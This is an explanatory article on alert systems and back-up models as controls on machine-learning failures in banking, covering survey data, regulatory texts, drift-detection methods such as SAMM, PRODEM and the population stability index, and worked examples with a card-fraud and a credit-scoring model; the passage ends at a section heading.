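# Alert systems and back-up models as controls on machine-learning failure in banking

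## What the two controls are, how common they are and what the rules require

Banks use machine-learning models, programs that derive rules from past data, to approve card payments, score loan applicants and flag transfers that may be money laundering. A model can go wrong even when the computers around it work normally. Input data may be corrupted, customers may change their habits, or a new version may contain a mistake, and the bank then makes bad decisions in rapid succession. Two controls limit the damage. An alert notifies staff when the model behaves unexpectedly, and a back-up model takes over while they repair the original.

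Both controls are part of model risk management, the routines a bank uses to check that its models work and to limit the losses when they do not. These routines have to cover more than the model itself, because a fault elsewhere in the system can give the customer the same wrong answer. *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2019), the Bank of England's report on a survey it ran with the conduct regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), uses the term "ML application" for the whole system of data feeds, input preparation, model and underlying computers. The system also includes the decision rule that turns the model's output into an action.

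### One card payment

An invented example shows where each control acts. At 14:05 a customer taps a card to pay £240 in an electronics shop. The shop's terminal sends a request to the bank that issued the card, which decides while the customer waits at the till. The bank's ML application gathers the inputs (the amount, the shop's country, the time since the last payment, the customer's usual spending), and the model turns them into a fraud score between 0 and 1. Under its decision rule, the bank approves the payment if the score is below 0.7, requires the customer to confirm it on a phone if the score is between 0.7 and 0.9, and refuses it if the score is higher.

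The feed that supplies the shop's country broke five minutes earlier and now delivers blanks. The training data contained few blanks, most of them in fraudulent payments, so the model gives this legitimate payment a score of 0.93 and the bank refuses it.

A transaction alert is a message to a fraud analyst or the customer that a payment looks suspicious. A model alert goes to the team that runs the model and concerns the model itself, its inputs or its outputs. It might be sent because the bank has refused 1.5% of payments in the last ten minutes, against a usual 0.5%, or because a third of the country fields are empty. Fraud models routinely produce transaction alerts, and a bank can have thousands of them a day without a single model alert.

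The difference matters most during a failure. While the feed is broken, transaction alerts multiply and many of them are wrong, but an analyst who reviews them one at a time notices only a heavier workload. A person or program has to count across payments to see that the model is at fault. If the blanks had lowered the scores instead, transaction alerts would have dwindled, and the analyst would have had little to review while fraudulent payments went through.

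A team can base a model alert on the model's inputs, its outputs, or the true results once these are known. The true results are the best evidence, but they come last. A cardholder may notice a fraudulent payment only on the monthly statement, and a borrower who will default may pay on time for a year. An alert that must arrive within minutes therefore has to rely on inputs and outputs, which show that something has changed but not whether the decisions have become worse.

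After a model alert, the team can move live decisions to a back-up model, which is a second model or set of rules that does the same or a similar job. This move is called the switch-over. The back-up might be a short list of rules that approves payments of up to £300 at shops where the customer has paid before and asks for confirmation otherwise. A bank can also intervene in other ways, which differ in what happens to the next payment in the queue.

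| Control | What sets it off | What happens to the next payment |
|---|---|---|
| Model alert | A measurement outside its normal range | The faulty model scores it, until somebody acts |
| Human-in-the-loop | Every decision, or every decision of a chosen kind | It waits until a person approves the model's decision |
| Guardrail | Unacceptable output, without human action | The model is off, and the bank needs another way to decide |
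| Kill switch | Usually a person's command | The system has stopped, and nothing stands in its place |
| Rollback | A command, usually after a faulty release | An earlier version of the same model scores it |
| Switch-over to a back-up model | A command from a person or a program | The second model or set of rules scores it |

Human-in-the-loop review suits a mortgage application, where a day's wait does little harm, but is too slow for a customer at a till. A kill switch works well where stopping is safe, such as when a bank pauses marketing offers for an afternoon. But if the bank stops scoring card payments, it must either approve them all unchecked or refuse them all. A guardrail with no back-up leaves the bank with the same choice. Rollback repairs only faults introduced with a model's new version, so it would not help in the example, where last month's version reads the same broken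 feed.

Some arithmetic shows how an alert and a back-up share the work. Let the faulty model wrongly refuse *f* more payments a minute than a healthy one, and let the back-up, being cruder, wrongly refuse *b* more. The alert comes *D* minutes after the fault, the switch-over takes a further *S* minutes, and the repair is finished *R* minutes after the alert. The total of extra wrong refusals is then

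*f* × (*D* + *S*) + *b* × (*R* − *S*).

At 1,000 payments a minute, the rise in refusals from 0.5% to 1.5% makes *f* equal to 10 wrong refusals a minute. Take *b* as 3, *D* as 20, *S* as 10 and *R* as 340. The fault then causes 3,600 wrong refusals without a back-up and 1,290 with one. If the alert comes after five hours instead of twenty minutes, the total rises by 2,800 whether or not the bank has a back-up. Neither control can replace the other, because the length of the first phase, when wrong refusals run at the full rate, depends on the alert, while the back-up reduces wrong refusals during the repair.

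The formula also gives the harm done by acting on a false alarm, which is an alert raised when nothing is wrong. This might happen on the first day of the Christmas sales, when honest customers spend unusually. If the team switches over for an hour, the bank wrongly refuses 180 payments that its healthy model would have approved. A team that has done this a few times will wait longer before it acts on the next alert, which lengthens *S*. If the back-up makes more errors than the faulty model (*b* exceeds *f*), switching over does harm even when the alert is right.

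### How a model and its controls can fail

A sudden fault, such as the broken feed, is easier to notice than gradual change. In data drift, the inputs become different from those the bank used to train the model, for example because customers buy more online or travel less. In concept drift, the relation between input and outcome changes, so the same input calls for a different answer. For example, a £2 payment to a car park used to mean very little. Once thieves begin to test stolen card numbers with tiny payments, it may be the best sign of fraud available, but the model still gives it a low score. A bank can detect data drift by comparing today's inputs with last year's. Concept drift can leave the inputs unchanged, in which case the bank can detect it only from the outcomes, which arrive later.

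A silent failure produces no alert, because the output still looks normal or there is no output. For example, if a tenth of payments never reach a model, it makes no measurable errors on them and its refusal rate stays the same. To catch this, a bank has to measure how many payments should have reached the model as well as how many did.

Back-up models also have a weakness, common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition makes the main model and its back-up fail together. If the back-up rules in the example also use the shop's country, the blanks disable both the rules and the main model. Two models trained on the same past data can also fail together when customers start to behave in a way that data doesn't include. A second model protects a bank only to the extent that it fails at different times from the first, and the number of models a bank owns is a poor guide to how often that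 happens.

### How many firms have them

The fullest public evidence on how common the controls are comes from surveys that the Bank of England and the FCA ran in 2019, 2022, 2024 and 2026, and from one that the Bank ran alone in 2020 on the effects of Covid. Their respondents include insurers, fund managers and payment firms as well as banks.

For the first survey, the two authorities sent questionnaires to 287 firms and received 106 responses. The response rate was 81% among firms the Bank approached and 28% among those the FCA approached. The Bank of England warned that the sample leaned towards larger firms and probably towards those already using machine learning, and that it did not represent the whole industry. Each firm described two of its applications, and the figures on safeguards are percentages of these applications, not of firms.

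Alert systems were the most common safeguard in 2019, followed in the Bank's ranking by human-in-the-loop, back-up systems, guardrails and kill switches. Guardrails covered 40% of use cases, so back-up systems must have covered at least 40% and kill switches at most 40%. One plausible reason back-up systems were more common than kill switches is that many of the models had replaced older sets of rules, which firms could keep available.

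Alert systems ranked first in the survey, but the true share of applications with alerts about the model itself may well be lower than the reported figure. The Bank defined alert systems as systems that flag unusual or unexpected actions to employees. It evidently meant alerts about the model, since it mentioned their use for spotting a model that no longer works as intended. But the most common uses of machine learning in the survey included fraud detection and anti-money-laundering work, where the model's normal function is to flag unusual actions to employees. A firm could reasonably have counted its transaction alerts under this definition, and it is impossible to tell how many did.

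The Bank's account of guardrails is narrow in a different way. It presented them as protection against models that keep learning after release and move outside their original limits. That can happen, but a model left unchanged for two years also drifts if its customers change, and its output may stay within every limit as it becomes less accurate.

In 2022 the authorities surveyed 168 firms, and 71 responded. The Bank of England's *Machine learning in UK financial services* (2022) reports that the responses again tilted towards large firms, with none from small fintech companies or start-ups. This time the authorities specified which applications firms should describe. Forty-five firms described their most advanced application, and 34 described one in a critical business area. Ten firms used machine learning, but not in a critical area.

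According to AlixPartners, a consulting firm that summarised the 2022 survey, 42% of respondents used some form of monitoring to manage the risks of machine learning but gave no details of the specific safeguards on their applications. The three controls that respondents named most often were alert systems, human-in-the-loop and back-up systems, which were also the top three in 2019.

In both 2019 and 2022, the most common way to validate a model, meaning to check it before and after release, was to track the results of its decisions against a benchmark, such as a target for profit or customer satisfaction. Checks on data quality came second. About 81% of respondents used these methods in 2022, up from two thirds in 2019. Other firms varied the model's inputs to see how its outputs changed, or used tools that explain its inner workings. Benchmark tracking can trigger a model alert directly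 if the firm sets a threshold and names somebody who must respond when the figure crosses it. However, the alert will be late if the outcomes being tracked take a long time to appear.

In 63% of the 2022 cases, the firm validated its application by comparing the results with those of a model that did not use machine learning, up from about half in 2019. A firm that makes this comparison has, or once had, a second way of doing the job, and a simple model of an older type is a natural candidate for a back-up. Yet the firm may have made the comparison only once, before release, on historical records. A model that scored last year's payments over a weekend on an analyst's computer has no connection to the live feeds and may be far too slow to check payments at a till. The category also includes A–B testing, in which a firm splits live cases between two models and compares the results. In that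 case the second model handles real customers and is much closer to being a usable replacement. Because the 63% covers both situations, it is best read as a generous upper estimate of how many applications had a potential substitute of this older type.

The third survey widened the subject from machine learning to artificial intelligence generally and drew 118 responses. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that, of the firms that used AI, 88% said they monitored their models using accuracy and related measures, 74% operational efficiency, and 72% robustness and stability. These figures cover only what firms measure, not how quickly they learn of a problem. A firm that monitors accuracy could do so through a monthly report or an alert sent within minutes.

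After an alert, staff must work out what is wrong before they can choose between a repair, a rollback and a switch-over. In 2024, however, 46% of the firms that used or planned to use AI said that they only partly understood the technologies they had, largely because outside suppliers had built them. Only 2% of use cases made decisions with full autonomy, though 55% had some degree of automation. In most applications, a person was therefore still close enough to the decision to have some chance of noticing trouble without an alert.

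The Bank of England and the FCA published the fourth survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), a legal briefing, reports that the survey had 196 respondents, of whom 105 answered the full questionnaire. The share of firms using AI was 86%, up from 75% two years earlier, though according to the briefing both the group of respondents and the scope of the questions had changed.

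In the 2026 survey, firms more often had controls on data risks before deployment than continuous monitoring and review afterwards, according to Legal 500. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, similarly reports that human approval, review before deployment and checks on suppliers were widespread, while continuous monitoring and periodic review were significantly less common. This gap matters here because model alerts and switch-overs are both used after deployment. Only a minority of firms had tested their fallback plans for leaving a cloud supplier.

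Bankers outside Britain gave similar answers in the same month. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports a survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by the research firm FT Longitude, the software company SAS and Microsoft. Only 19% of the banks monitored their models for drift in real time, 36% continuously retrained or updated them, and 42% had no defined kill switch for a model that crossed preset limits. SAS and Microsoft benefit if banks think they need more software, so the survey may overstate these gaps. Its definition of a kill switch also combines two controls. A device that turns off a model once it crosses a preset limit is a guardrail if it works automatically and a kill switch if a person has to press it.

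Comparing the 40% of use cases that had guardrails in 2019 with the 58% of banks that did not report lacking a kill switch in 2026 cannot show whether controls have become more common. The first figure counts applications at British financial firms of many kinds, while the second counts banks around the world, under a different definition. The British surveys do not form a consistent series either, because the authorities asked different firms each time, changed the questions, and moved from machine learning to the wider category of AI just as chatbots and other generative systems were spreading.

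A more serious limit is that all these figures record only whether a control exists. An alert sent to a mailbox nobody reads counts as an alert system, and a back-up model that nobody has run since it was installed counts as a back-up. To learn whether the controls work, a surveyor would have to ask how long the last real fault went unnoticed, what share of last year's alerts were false, when the firm last moved live decisions to its back-up, and what happened to customers when it did. None of the published figures above covers these points, so the evidence has to come from incidents and experiments.

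### What the rules ask of banks

General rules on bank models are fairly firm about monitoring and looser about back-ups. In the United States the central text for many years was SR 11-7, a letter that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011 together with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the supervisor of national banks. It divides validation into three parts: assessing whether the model's design is sound, monitoring the model after release, and comparing its predictions with what actually happened. Monitoring includes benchmarking, or comparing the model with an alternative, which many British firms also reported doing. The letter contains no general requirement for a standby model, but it does tell banks to have contingency plans in case an outside supplier's model becomes unavailable.

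Supervisors can revise or replace guidance such as SR 11-7 by issuing another letter, so a bank has to check the 2011 wording against later texts. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that British bankers still cited SR 11-7 as the American approach at three roundtables the Bank held in late 2025.

The British counterpart is Supervisory Statement 1/23, or SS1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks. It took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles do not depend on any particular technology, but the Bank of England deliberately included factors relevant to AI models, as Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector* notes. The fourth principle, on independent validation,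 includes monitoring a model's performance over time. Under the fifth, a bank needs procedures for correcting the output of badly performing models by judgement, restricting their use, and referring the problem to people with the authority to act. The principle leaves it to the bank whether to keep a back-up model, which would let it withdraw the main model and still serve customers.

Several participants at the roundtables called SS1/23 pragmatic, but some doubted that the usual way of meeting such expectations would last. Validators have traditionally tried to understand how a model gets from input to output. Several participants argued that this was no longer tenable for the most complex systems, and that the rise of AI agents, which carry out chains of actions by themselves, was also making human-in-the-loop oversight harder to sustain. They wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and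 limits on outcomes. If supervisors adopt this approach, banks will rely more on alerts than they do now, because they will have given up some of the earlier checks on how models work.

The FCA went a little further on back-ups in October 2026, when it published examples of good and poor practice. Firms should stress-test their AI systems and maintain fallback options, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA made no new rules. It told firms to apply existing ones in proportion to their size and use of AI, as National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) explains. Its examples of good practice include continuing monitoring with clear routes for escalation. Its examples of poor practice include firms that introduced AI tools before settling who was responsible, and where staff had no clear way to escalate risks that emerged.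 In such a firm, a model alert would have reached someone with no power to order a switch to the back-up.

Of these texts, only the European Union's AI Act expressly mentions back-ups for AI systems. Article 15 requires systems in the Act's high-risk class to be as resilient as possible against errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include back-up or fail-safe plans, so a second model is one way to comply but is not required. Article 14 adds that the people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, in effect a kill switch.

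The high-risk class includes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, with an exception for those that detect financial fraud. Article 15 can therefore apply to a European bank's credit-scoring model, but would not apply to the model that refused the £240 card payment. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for creditworthiness systems to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

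## Alerts on a card-fraud model

Proof that a card payment was fraudulent usually comes late, as a chargeback (the reversal of a payment that the cardholder has disputed). In *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels*, Sethi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) put the delay at one to six months and attribute it to the time taken by disputes, investigations and chargebacks.

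Chargebacks also reveal only the fraud that the model let through, because nobody can charge back a refused payment. Even a complete record shows almost nothing about the honest customers the model turned away. In one of the datasets that Sethi and colleagues used, the issuing bank had declined about half of all transactions, and the fraud rate of 0.42% covers only the approved ones. The broken country feed in the £240 example made the bank refuse legitimate payments, and chargebacks would never have revealed that fault. A monitor therefore has to rely mainly on inputs and scores.

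### How SAMM raises an alarm

*Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes SAMM, a system for monitoring machine-learning models that the three developed as employees of Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. SAMM raises an alarm when the distribution of a model's recent scores differs from that of the scores just before them. It is designed to work without information on which payments were fraudulent.

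SAMM keeps two windows of payments. The target window holds the most recent payments, by default as many as arrive in half an average day. The reference window holds three days' worth of payments from immediately before those. Both windows move forward with every new payment.

SAMM then sorts the scores in each window into a histogram and calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of reference payments in score band *i*, *q*ᵢ the share of recent payments in that band, and *m*ᵢ the average of the two. The divergence is

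½ Σ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σ *q*ᵢ log₂(*q*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ).

The divergence is 0 when the histograms are identical and 1 when they have no band in common. Suppose the invented example has just three bands, and the healthy model scores 98.5% of payments low enough to approve, 1% in the band that requires confirmation and 0.5% in the band that leads to refusal. After the feed breaks, the shares are 96.5%, 2% and 1.5%. Refusals have tripled, but the divergence between the two sets is only about 0.003 because nearly all payments still score low.

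A limit that looks sensible on a scale from 0 to 1 could therefore miss a serious fault, so SAMM bases its threshold on the model's own history and raises an alarm when the divergence exceeds the 95th percentile of past values. To avoid storing all those values, it keeps a short list of estimated percentiles and adjusts them slightly with each new payment. In a stable stream, about 5% of values exceed the threshold even if nothing is wrong, which over 212 days is the equivalent of 10 to 11 days of payments. These high values tend to come in runs, so there are far fewer separate alarms than high values.

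Each alarm comes with a report on what changed. SAMM trains a second, temporary model to distinguish payments in the target window from those in the reference window, using all their features and their scores. The features this model relies on most are the most likely to have changed. In the example, the shop's country should rank first, because blanks were rare until the feed broke. Before training this model, SAMM removes features that simply increase with time, such as a running transaction number, since these would separate the two windows without explaining the alarm.

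The report also lists the payments, typically 100, that most clearly belong to the recent window. As a check, SAMM removes the top-ranked payments from that window and recalculates the divergence. If those payments caused the alarm, the divergence falls faster than it does when SAMM removes payments at random.

### How well it worked

Pinto and colleagues ran SAMM on more than 22 million online transactions from a mobility company with three regions and an online retailer with two. Each region had its own fraud model. The data came from merchants rather than banks, but the models did the same kind of work as a card issuer's.

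Because there was no list of past faults, data scientists who worked with the data every day rated 100 reports from 1 to 5. Of these, 52 came from real alarms and 48 from "valleys", moments when the two windows were almost identical. The raters did not know which were which. They were significantly more confident that a report described a true alarm when it came from a real alarm (*p* = 0.037), and the gap widened once they saw the removal check. But they did not see a significantly clearer pattern in the transactions listed in those reports (*p* = 0.22).

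This evidence is modest because valleys are the calmest moments in the stream, which makes the comparison easy, and because the study did not measure how many real faults SAMM missed or how many of its alarms were false. The researchers also had an interest in the result, since their employer, Feedzai, planned to include SAMM in its product. In a later post about the product, Feedzai described a two-week reference period and said that deployment with clients was still to come.

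The results were weaker for the retailer, probably because a single threshold did not suit the whole period. The researchers had expected more anomalies there and lowered the threshold to the 85th percentile. In one region, the release of a new model version caused a large peak in the divergence, which then settled at a different level. The lower threshold suited the period after the release but was probably too low before it and would have produced many false alarms. A bank could restart the monitor's history on the date it releases a new model.

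### What to watch

Scores are only one of the signals available. Others become available sooner or later and miss different faults.

| Signal | When it is available | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Within minutes | Empty fields, changed formats, new customer habits | New fraud that resembles ordinary payments |
| Scores | Within minutes | Input changes that affect the model's output | Changes that cancel out across customers |
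| Approval rate | Within minutes | Errors in the decision rule as well as the model | More refusals in one group, fewer in another |
| Response time | Within seconds | Overloaded or failing computers | Wrong scores that arrive on time |
| Confirmed fraud | After weeks or months | Fraud that the model let through | Wrong refusals and all recent faults |

An overall refusal rate can be especially misleading. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulates a fraud model whose wrong refusals shift from some customer groups to others without increasing in total. Neither the overall refusal rate nor fraud losses triggered an alert. A bank can only find such a fault if it also counts refusals by customer group, which multiplies the number of signals to monitor.

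Banks that publish their monitoring practices watch many signals. According to *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025), the digital bank Nubank monitors every input field of a live credit-default model, along with totals such as daily transaction counts and spending. The totals can reveal payments that never reach the model.

No set of inputs and scores can reveal every fault, however. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, a study from American Express, explain the limit by splitting the joint probability of inputs *x* and outcomes *y* into two factors:

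P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*).

Data drift changes the mix of transactions the model receives, while concept drift changes the probability that a given transaction is fraudulent. A monitor cannot measure concept drift without data on which transactions turned out to be fraudulent. Tracking the model's scores is no substitute for that data, because an unchanged model gives the same scores to the same inputs.

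An experiment in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* supports this. Solozobov (2026), an independent researcher, added artificial drift to a public set of about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of indirect signs detected the drift in every test where the inputs changed, but in no test where only the relation between inputs and fraud changed. In practice, many attacks change both. The card-testing thieves in the earlier example also increase the number of £2 payments, which a monitor can detect. Thieves whose payments resemble ordinary ones in type and number are much harder to find before the chargebacks arrive.

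### Predicting the model's mistakes

Sethi and colleagues at Mastercard built PRODEM to estimate a fraud model's current performance while outcomes are still missing. It trains a second, more complex model on older payments with known outcomes to predict which payments the fraud model will get wrong, then adds up these predictions for recent payments. It raises an alert if the estimated share of fraud caught, measured by value, falls below 75% of its usual level, or if estimated false positives (legitimate payments marked as fraud) rise more than 25% above their usual level.

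PRODEM was tested on two Mastercard datasets in which a fraud model deteriorated over six months. It raised an alert in month 4 on both, a month earlier than the best of the simpler methods. On the transaction dataset, it estimated that false positives had risen by 170%, and the actual rise was 201%. Its estimates of the fall in the value of fraud caught were less reliable. It estimated a fall of 34% on the transaction dataset, where the actual fall was 56%, and 51% on the other, where it was 32%. A bank could use these estimates to decide that a model needs attention, but they are too inaccurate for calculating its losses.

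A bank might not gain a full month. One of the simpler methods, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In this study it raised no alert until month 6, which is surprisingly late because the dataset has over 3 million payments a month, enough for the test to normally react to trivial differences. The comparison may therefore overstate PRODEM's advantage. The experiment also began in the month after the second model's training data ended, whereas a real bank would first have to wait for the outcomes of those training payments. Since both fraud models deteriorated, the study does not show how often PRODEM would raise an alert about a healthy one.

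### How long a window to use

A short window gives faster alerts but more false alarms. At the invented bank's 1,000 payments a minute, a healthy model refuses an average of five payments a minute. By chance, it will refuse ten or more in about 3% of minutes, or about 46 times a day. Over ten minutes, it refuses about 50, give or take 7, so the 150 refusals caused by the broken feed stand out.

SAMM's default target window of half a day would be too long to catch this fault quickly. After twenty minutes, payments affected by the fault make up less than 3% of the window, and its refusal rate has risen only from 0.5% to 0.53%. Pinto and colleagues designed the system for changes that take a few hours to a few days. A bank that wants an alert within twenty minutes also needs a shorter window and enough payments to fill it. At ten payments a minute instead of 1,000, a ten-minute window would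 contain an average of 0.5 refusals when the model is working properly and 1.5 during the fault, too few to tell the difference.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records in which nothing had changed, to measure how strongly false alarms depend on the amount of data. The population stability index, a measure common in credit scoring, raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day's batch had 50 records, and on fewer than two days when it had 200. These batch sizes do not apply directly to card payments, which have different features and far larger volumes.

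In very large samples, almost any difference is statistically significant. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of working supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. An alert threshold for a busy payment stream should therefore set a minimum size of change as well as a significance level.

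### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms if a team checks enough signals often enough. In an invented example, a team checks 100 signals every hour, and each check has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The team would get an average of 2.4 false alarms a day, or 876 a year. If six real faults occur in a year and the monitor catches 90% of them, with one alert each, about 0.6% of alerts are real.

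The team could raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01%. The monitor would then catch, say, 70% of the faults. There would be 88 false alarms a year, and about 4.6% of alerts would be real. If a false alarm takes half an hour to dismiss, the higher threshold would save 394 hours of work a year. But the team would miss 1.8 faults a year instead of 0.6. In the earlier example, an alert after five hours instead of twenty minutes led to 2,800 more wrong refusals. If each of the 1.2 additional missed faults does that much extra harm, the bank would wrongly refuse about 3,400 more payments a year. This calculation leaves out how people respond to many alerts, a problem that featured in Citigroup's 2022 trading error.

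The right alarm threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed faults would each do. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* uses a lower threshold for its fraud model than for a trading model, accepting more false alarms because an undetected fault could break fair-lending law. Even with the lower threshold, the monitor detected only 83% of the weaker drifts.

Grouping related signals can reduce the number of false alerts without raising the threshold. A broken country feed might set off alarms for the country field, the share of foreign payments, the scores and the refusal rate within the same hour, but the team needs only one message. False alarms also come in groups, for instance when a public holiday changes several signals together. Suppose grouping turns the 876 false alarms into 250 messages. The monitor still catches 5.4 faults a year, and the share of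 alerts that are real rises from 0.6% to 2.1%.

The team can then rank the messages by likely loss, estimated from the number of payments affected, their value and the size of the change. If it investigates the top 100 messages a year and these include five of the real faults, 5% of its investigations find a fault. That rate is slightly better than with the higher threshold, and the team misses fewer faults. But ranking works badly for faults whose cost is hidden at first, such as blank fields that lower the scores instead of raising them.

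Waiting for confirmation also reduces false alarms. A sample specification for a payment-fraud monitor, arc42's *fraud detection drift detected within 1 hour*, requires a change in the scores to exceed its limit at two consecutive checks. This filters out brief fluctuations but delays every real alert by one interval. Two checks in quick succession often use many of the same payments, so the second provides less confirmation than an independent check would.

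### Slow changes

A moving reference window can miss gradual change. With SAMM's default settings, the middle of the target window is 1.75 days later than the middle of the reference window. If a gradual attack raises the share of high scores by 0.01 percentage points a day, the share will have risen by a full point after 100 days, as much as refusals rose when the feed broke. But the difference between the two windows will never have exceeded 0.0175 points. A two-week reference window would raise this to about 0.07 points, which is still small. The threshold also adapts, which can make the attack even harder to detect. If the attack slowly increases the divergence, the higher values enter the history and raise the 95th percentile.

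An experiment outside banking suggests that detection can fail abruptly. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) added drift of varying strength to simulated control tasks, and found that drift was almost never detected below a narrow range of strengths and almost always detected above it. Where that range fell depended partly on the detector's settings. An attacker who keeps the drift just below it might go unnoticed for a long time, though the simulations did not include an attacker.

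Feedzai's patent, also called *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams*, partly addresses the problem. After an alarm, the monitor can freeze the reference window until the divergence falls below the threshold again, which keeps a continuing fault from becoming part of what counts as normal. But this helps only if an alarm has gone off. To catch slow changes, a bank needs a second comparison, with a fixed period such as the weeks after the model's release. That comparison will also raise alarms about Christmas shopping and every lasting change in customers' habits, so it is better suited to a weekly review than to immediate alerts.

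### Who receives the alert

Pinto and colleagues give three causes for a sudden change in scores, and each calls for a different response. If a popular item goes on sale, the bank or merchant may want to make the model less strict, so that it refuses fewer honest customers. During a fraud attack, it may want to make the model stricter. If a data field has disappeared, engineers have to repair the feed. A team that mistook an attack for a sale would make the model less strict just when it was letting fraud through.

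An alert therefore has to reach people who can tell these causes apart. The SAMM study's weakest result concerns this task, since the reports did not make the underlying pattern significantly clearer. The bank could sensibly send the alert to the team that runs the model, with a fraud analyst available to examine the listed payments and an engineer to check the feeds. Somebody must also have the authority to act. *ChequeMark* (2026), a proposal for a model that detects fraudulent business deposits, would have the monitor request retraining automatically but require approval before it starts. Retraining would not fix a broken feed, however. If a feed breaks at 14:00 on a weekday, the bank needs somebody who can order a switch-over within minutes.

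## Credit-scoring models in the Covid-19 shock

In March 2020 the economy changed within weeks for every lender at once, whereas a broken data feed usually affects one bank and can be repaired by an engineer. Governments closed shops and restaurants, then subsidised wages and guaranteed loans to limit the damage. Banks had trained their credit-scoring models, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default, on data from years in which nothing similar happened.

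In August 2020 the Bank of England asked banks how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports the answers of 26 banks, which held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35%, or about nine banks, said Covid had harmed their models' performance. The answers distinguish only small effects from large ones, so they don't show how far accuracy fell. They also cover every use of machine learning, including fraud detection and customer service.

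Many banks could not yet have known whether their credit-scoring models had held up. A loan made in March 2020 was five months old at the time of the survey, and banks usually judge a score by how the loan performs over twelve months. The other 65% therefore include banks whose models had held up and, probably, banks that had no evidence either way.

In *A Spatio-Temporal Machine Learning Model for Mortgage Credit Risk*, Kündig and Sigrist (2024) used public records to forecast defaults on about 539,000 American mortgages. They compared conventional linear models with boosted trees, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. They measured each model's AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who kept paying. Every model's AUC fell in 2020 and then recovered. A master's thesis by Sugandhita (2022) also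 found that predictions of mortgage default became substantially worse in 2020, and that adding economic indicators helped only slightly.

Part of that fall may come from how defaults are counted. Kündig and Sigrist count a loan as defaulted once it is 90 days late, which could include borrowers who had permission to skip payments and later caught up. AUC also varies a good deal for other reasons. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, studied models that predict early mortgage repayment and estimated that 70% to 78% of the monthly variation in one model's AUC would have occurred even if the relation between scores and outcomes had stayed fixed. These estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that a single month of poor AUC is weak grounds for an alert.

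### The population stability index

While they wait for outcomes, lenders commonly check whether today's applicants still resemble those in the data used to build the model. The usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The bank divides the scores into bands and calculates

PSI = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *e*ᵢ) × ln(*a*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ),

where *e*ᵢ is the expected share of applicants in band *i*, *a*ᵢ is the actual share and ln is the natural logarithm. If the shares match, the index is zero. Every difference adds to it, whether the band has grown or shrunk.

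In the invented example below, the bank chose its bands so that each held 20% of applicants when it built the model. The last column shows the model's predicted default rate for each band.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to PSI | Predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (riskiest) | 20% | 10% | 0.069 | 10% |
| 2 | 20% | 15% | 0.014 | 5% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 3% |
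| 4 | 20% | 25% | 0.011 | 1.5% |
| 5 (safest) | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 0.5% |

The contributions add up to about 0.135. By convention, a value below 0.1 indicates no substantial change, a value from 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and a higher value a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) traces this convention to a textbook by Lewis. A bank might investigate a result of 0.135 and consider rebuilding the model if the result were 0.3.

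These cut-offs are rules of thumb that nobody derived from the losses that follow a shift of a given size. Practice varies, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2. The cut-offs also stay the same whatever the number of applicants. Du Pisanie and colleagues explain that the PSI that chance alone can produce shrinks as the sample grows and rises with the number of bands. If the expected shares are fixed and the applicant population has not changed, then in one month out of twenty the PSI for five bands exceeds roughly 9.5 divided by the number of applicants. For 100 applicants that limit is 0.095, so a small lender will sometimes cross 0.1 by chance. With ten bands the limit rises to 0.17. For 10,000 applicants and five bands it is about 0.001, so a PSI of 0.05 is certainly a real change, though it would be dismissed under the customary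 cut-offs.

A significance test would be no better, since in large samples it reacts to trivial changes, as it does with card payments. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest measuring the size of the change instead, for example with the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each band. The overlap in the table is 85%, a figure that a credit committee can understand without statistical training.

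PSI also doesn't show the direction of the change. If the actual shares were reversed, with 30% of applicants in the riskiest band and 10% in the safest, the index would still be 0.135.

### What inputs and scores cannot show

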